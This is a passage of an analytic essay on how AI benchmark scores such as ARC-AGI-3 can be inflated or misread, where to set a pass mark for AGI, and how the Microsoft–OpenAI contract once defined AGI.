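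Keeping the best of several honest runs can inflate a score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol with the Schema harness. But OpenAI's changes, some of which favored Anthropic, may have an innocent explanation. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch, as companies settle the details of the model and the test. Chen suggests that companies explain each change to a published score.

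An outside tester can prevent selective reruns and test every model under the same conditions, but it has to pay for the runs, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars each on ARC-AGI-3. It also can't see what a company put into the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, can keep specially designed harnesses off its official leaderboard, but it has to rely on what companies disclose about training.

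New tasks solve the problem of leaks for a while, but they are expensive if people write them. The foundation needed its own game studio to produce 135 usable games. Software can generate tasks much more cheaply, but developers can then generate the same kind for practice. New tasks also make scores hard to compare with earlier results. If a model scores 60% on this year's tasks and last year's model scored 50% on last year's, the difference could come from the tasks. Testers can rule this out by running both models on the same set.

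The most direct way to check a benchmark is to compare its scores with success in real use. Only 31% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. OpenAI points to GDPval, whose privately written tasks and human judges reduce the problems of memorization and narrow grading, but acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources. Real work is also harder to repeat under identical conditions than a game. A sensible compromise would be to use tests that take fewer resources often and check them against real work occasionally, especially after a sudden jump in scores.

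### What the 2026 jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows

OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from under 1% to 62.7% over two model releases in 2026. Some people see this as progress in general ability, and others suspect that OpenAI prepared its models for this kind of game.

The scoring formula magnifies improvements whether they come from general ability or from practice, so the size of the jump doesn't show which one caused it. Suppose a game has six levels, and a system that passes a level always plays it as efficiently as a person. If the system has a 50% chance of passing each level it reaches, its expected score is about 9%. If the chance rises to 90%, the expected score is 64%. Later levels count more, and the system can reach them only by passing the earlier ones, so a large but unremarkable improvement on each level produces a much larger one in the total score.

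The way the models play supports the first reading. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto's essay on GPT-5.6 Sol's July result, draws on ARC Prize's analysis of the model's games. Sol almost always figured out how a game worked, which earlier models had rarely done, but it lost later because it couldn't turn this knowledge into a long enough plan. In one game, it discovered that it had to move pieces out of the way until it needed them. Astra then learned to plan as well, and it did so in private games with many mechanics missing from the public ones, so memorizing the public games would not produce this ability.

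There is also some evidence from another game. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game was released after Sol's training data ended, although that data probably included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire. One win doesn't show how reliably Sol can win at new games.

Companies have a motive to prepare their models for ARC tests because they advertise their scores, and they have had the opportunity to prepare for ARC-AGI-3 since a preview made its format public in July 2025. A reader commenting on Alberto's essay argues that developers always beat such benchmarks by building large collections of similar games to train on, and that this defeats the purpose because intelligence consists of dealing with completely new situations. The reader gives no evidence that OpenAI did this, and nobody outside the company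 knows what games were in Astra's training data.

The 2026 contest shows that special preparation can produce a high score, even for a system that nobody considers generally intelligent. Designers could tailor their entries to these games, and according to the results that Faisal reports, the winning entry scored higher than Astra did with the standard harness in September. Preparation could therefore explain Astra's score too, but the contest doesn't show that it does.

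Astra's results on other tests are the best evidence against a broad advance. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra and its predecessor the same score, 61 points, on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra made up answers less often on a knowledge test and did better at long office tasks, but it got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning about long texts. If its general ability had risen as much as its ARC-AGI-3 score, we would expect improvement in most of these areas.

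However, an index like this mostly covers knowledge and skills that models have practiced in training. A model could become much better at learning unfamiliar things without improving at familiar ones, just as someone can get better at picking up new languages without becoming more fluent in English. The flat index is evidence against a general improvement in Astra's abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Astra got better at learning.

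Astra probably does have the ability to learn new games of this type, but how far that ability extends is still unclear. ARC Prize similarly calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but describes the benchmark's scope as tightly bounded.

OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing how many similar games its models trained on, or by training a smaller model with and without them and comparing the scores. Otherwise, the best test will be a format nobody has had time to prepare for. ARC-AGI-3 was once such a test. According to Alberto, Sol scored over 90% on both sets of grid puzzles but only 7.8% on the games. The harness caused part of that gap, but the gap also suggests that skill at one kind of ARC task carries over only partly to the next. The first scores on ARC-AGI-4 will therefore be more informative than later ones, provided the foundation keeps the format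 secret until it has tested existing models.

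## Where to set the pass mark for AGI

Even when a benchmark's scores are valid, someone must still decide how high a system has to score to count as AGI. For a speed test, a company can use its own accounts to set the pass mark. Suppose a shop's chatbot gets 100,000 requests a day, and the shop loses 50 cents in sales for every answer that takes more than three seconds to begin.

| Answers that begin in time | Late answers per day | Lost sales per day |
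|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | $2,500 |
| 99% | 1,000 | $500 |
| 99.9% | 100 | $50 |

If the hardware needed to get from 95% to 99% costs $600 a day, it is worth buying because it saves $2,000. Spending another $3,000 a day to reach 99.9% would save only $450 more, so the right target for this shop is "99% of requests within three seconds". A shop with more patient customers would choose a looser target.

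Nobody can do this calculation for AGI. A hospital that wants a system to read scans can work out how many mistakes it can tolerate, but no customer loses a known amount of money when a system falls 5% short of general intelligence. The pass mark therefore has to come from a definition of AGI, and people define AGI in conflicting ways.

### Necessary and sufficient tests

A test is necessary for AGI if every AGI would pass it, so a system that fails isn't AGI. A test is sufficient if only an AGI could pass it, so a system that passes is AGI. People arguing about AGI often misunderstand each other because they treat a necessary test as a sufficient one.

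Tasks that nearly everyone finds easy can serve as necessary tests for AGI. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 failed about 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles even with an enormous amount of computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes these puzzles as straightforward for people, and Chollet took such failures as a sign that o3 differed fundamentally from human intelligence.

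Failing a test is weaker evidence against a machine's generality if people often fail it too. People finished 42% of their attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a machine that fails one may still be as general as many of the people who tried it. A poor harness can also cause a failure, as it partly did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Extremely hard tasks can't be necessary tests for AGI. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in 2026. Mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859, so proving it can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence. It isn't sufficient either, because a system could prove theorems that no one else could prove and still forget what it learned last week.

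Passing a finite test also supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose we draw 300 tasks at random from a large collection, and a system solves them all. If it failed at 1% of the whole collection, it would have had only about a 5% chance of a perfect result (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). We can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1%, but only for that collection. Solving 300 grid puzzles, for example, doesn't show that a system can handle phone calls. To establish general intelligence this way, we would have to sample from a list of everything people can do or learn to do, and no such list exists.

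Short tests are more informative about people than about machines, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a good exam score can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could do.

### The marks compared

*A Definition of AGI* sets the pass mark at 100% across its ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues offer two reference points for DeepMind's framework, which are scoring above the human median on all ten faculties and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. Enterprise DNA, a training company, presents the median as the framework's threshold for AGI.

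The forecasting site Metaculus needs a pass mark precise enough to settle predictions, so it lists specific tasks. The easier of its two questions, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to do four things that Metaculus (2023) describes as easy for a typical college-educated person. The system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest; work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences; do well on the mathematics section of the SAT college-entrance exam; and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

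The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has four requirements:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine.
- Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware.
- Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions.
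- Solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview.

The prediction market Manifold, which copied the question, gives a looser human standard for this list, requiring that at least some people be able to do each thing.

Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". This is ARC Prize's rule, and it doesn't rely on a fixed list of tasks.

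| Source | Pass mark | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | 100% | 57% for GPT-5, the newest model with a published score |
| DeepMind, lower point | Above the median on all ten faculties | Framework published without the tasks |
| DeepMind, higher point | 99th percentile on all ten faculties | Framework published without the tasks |
| Metaculus, harder question | Four feats by one system | Forecasters' estimate: April 15, 2030 |
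| ARC Prize | No task left that is easy for people and hard for AI | New test in preparation |

Most people would miss the first three marks. Under the assumptions that put 1 person in 11 above the median on all ten faculties, only about 1 in 100,000 reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. We call people who miss these marks generally intelligent, so a machine that misses them could be generally intelligent too. Meeting them makes more sense as evidence of unusually broad ability than as a minimum requirement for AGI.

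A pass mark of 100% would also exclude a system that scored 99% because it drew circles too slowly with a mouse but met every other requirement. Lowering the mark to 90% would fix that, but a system that can't store any new memories could then pass. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system could be called generally intelligent. A minimum score for each ability would handle both cases better, though someone would still have to choose the minimum.

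*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge AGI claims, finds another gap in the 100% mark. The definition does not state whether a system must start tasks on its own, so a system could score 100% and still need a person to prompt it every time.

Metaculus' criteria are easier to apply, because outsiders can check each one. But the list is short, and two hours of conversation can't show whether a system will remember anything a month later. The model car requirement, by contrast, would exclude a system that could do every desk job but couldn't control robotic hands, although DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework doesn't require physical skills.

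ARC Prize's rule best handles the problem of developers learning to beat a test, since designers can always look for new weaknesses. But the rule has no stopping point. If designers find no easy task that defeats a system, they may have run out of ideas, and the rule doesn't specify how long they must try. *ARC-AGI-3* already reports that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. The foundation could make the rule more useful by publishing how many ideas its designers test for each one that works. A rise from ten to 10,000 would show that the gap was closing, though not exactly when it closed.

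### Three marks that systems have met

The oldest of these marks is the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was human. A machine indistinguishable from a person would be chosen half the time. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of the conversations when it had instructions to play a humanlike character, and in 36% without those instructions.

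The study also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. Judges chose it as the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21% of the time, although GPT-4o was far more capable. The result evidently depended more on a convincing manner than on general ability. In *On Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2025) accepted that AI had passed the test but said we don't really know what that means. Researchers had designed the test as a thought experiment when passing it seemed impossible.

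The second mark was 85% on ARC-AGI, the score required for the contest's grand prize. In December 2024, o3 scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, but the prize also required the system to be efficient and open-source, and o3 was neither. The run cost $456,000, or $4,560 per task, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

Chollet predicted at the time that o3 might score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 6.5%. The 85% mark was not sufficient because a system could clear it and then do very badly on puzzles in the same format.

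Two years later, four contest teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with systems built for grid puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the winner received the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

ARC-AGI-3 had the most carefully stated pass mark, which was to match human action efficiency on unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra reached this mark in September 2026 with the harness that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

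The foundation also said that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is a necessary condition, and no model had met it by December, when the best score was 81.2%. A later model that scores 100% will meet it, but that won't be sufficient to show that the model is an AGI.

### Whether the goalposts moved

A skeptic could object that each time a machine passes a test, someone says the test was never really about AGI and announces a harder one. *ARC-AGI-3* even describes the remaining gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". If designers can always respond to a pass with another test, no result could count as AGI.

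On the other reading, each test covered only part of general intelligence, and passing it made the missing parts easier to see. ELIZA's score shows how little a five-minute chat measures. The grid puzzles left out exploration, and ARC-AGI-3 left out language, other people and changing goals.

A fair way to choose between these readings is to check what the designers said before the result. ARC Prize does well by this standard. Chollet stated the general rule in 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out, and it hasn't changed since. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. People who treated the Turing test as proof of human-level intelligence until a machine passed it have a weaker defense.

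ARC-AGI-4 could change this assessment. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, and that it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger also describe its subject as open-ended innovation. They have already sketched how their puzzle-solving program, which uses no neural networks, might be extended to it.

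ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains its choice of subject by saying that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. This claim is hard to reconcile with AI's work in mathematics in 2026. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks AI can now work through open problems once someone has formalized them. Humans would then lead only in earlier steps, such as noticing a problem or inventing the concepts needed to state it.

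It is also unclear how a test could score invention. A grid puzzle has one correct answer, but a good invention may be one the judges did not expect. The test's designers could set problems that no known method solves and check whether the system's new method works, but they would need to be sure that the method was not in the system's training data.

ARC-AGI-4 could also conflict with the rule Chollet stated in 2024. Most people learn new games easily, but few produce an important new idea. The test will fit the rule if ordinary people can do its tasks, for example by improvising a tool from odd parts. If only exceptional people can, the foundation will have raised the standard from typical human ability to rare achievement, and the complaint about moving the goalposts will be justified.

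### A pass mark in a contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on a definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover AGI itself, so the companies needed a way to decide when OpenAI had built it. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) traces their attempts to define that point.

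OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, a definition too vague for a contract. According to The Information, a 2023 agreement instead defined reaching AGI as having systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This mark comes closest of all those proposed for AGI to the shop's three-second target, because it follows from what particular people wanted. But they wanted a return on their investment, and profit is poor evidence of general intelligence. A narrow system might pass by designing profitable drugs, and a general one might fail because its owner gave it away. Someone would also have had to use judgment to forecast the profits, since the systems only had to be *able* to generate them.

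In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRadar describes the earlier clause as vague and says OpenAI alone could trigger it. The panel's confirmation would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains, the sharing of revenue. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have lasted until that confirmation or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had reasons to want the panel to confirm AGI early, while Microsoft had reasons to want a delay.

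The companies said in February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed. But on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

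The two companies replaced a disputed scientific judgment with dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can check. Lawmakers have a similar problem when policies refer to AGI. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions. A law could name a specific ability or amount of computing instead of AGI.

### The claims of 2026, and who should judge them

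The new terms had been in place for almost five months when Greg Brockman made his claim about AGI in September 2026, so his remark had no effect on the payments to Microsoft. Under the old terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel.

Brockman and Jensen Huang did not name a test. When Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in November, he was referring only to work done at a computer. The most specific evidence in Astra's favor was its efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize itself did not accept this as proof of AGI.

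None of the marks in the table confirms these claims, partly because nobody has published the necessary results. For example, there is no published score for Astra or Fable 5.2 on the test in *A Definition of AGI*. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that a strong claim of AGI fails for the systems of 2025 if the standard is a well-educated adult, because of gaps such as long-term memory. Late in 2025, Metaculus' forecasters still estimated that AGI would arrive in 2030, so they evidently did not think any system had met all four of their criteria.

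A fixed score is useful for judging such claims because everyone knows the mark in advance, other testers can repeat the measurement, and a company can't argue that a failing system passed. But the score doesn't account for how a system reached it. o3's 87.5% alone didn't show how much its training on the public puzzles had helped. Experts can ask how a system was prepared, try tasks of their own, and give less weight to a test that has become easy to practice for.

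Experts also define AGI differently. Suppose a panel of Toby Walsh, Rebecca Johnson and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had all commented publicly on AGI, had judged Astra in September. It would probably have voted two to one against calling Astra AGI, since Walsh and Johnson doubted OpenAI's claim and Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago. If Brockman had replaced Walsh, the vote would probably have gone the other way, although Astra's abilities would have been the same.

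SPEC combines a fixed number with judgment. It publishes a threshold that helps decide whether a compiler optimization is legitimate, then rules on individual cases. An AGI panel could similarly publish its definition and a set of easy tasks before seeing a system. The panel would reject, without a vote, any system that failed those tasks under fair conditions. If a system passed, the panel would spend several months looking for other things that most people can do and the system can't, then publish what it found. Two panels might still reach different verdicts, but readers could tell whether the panels disagreed about the system or about the meaning of AGI.
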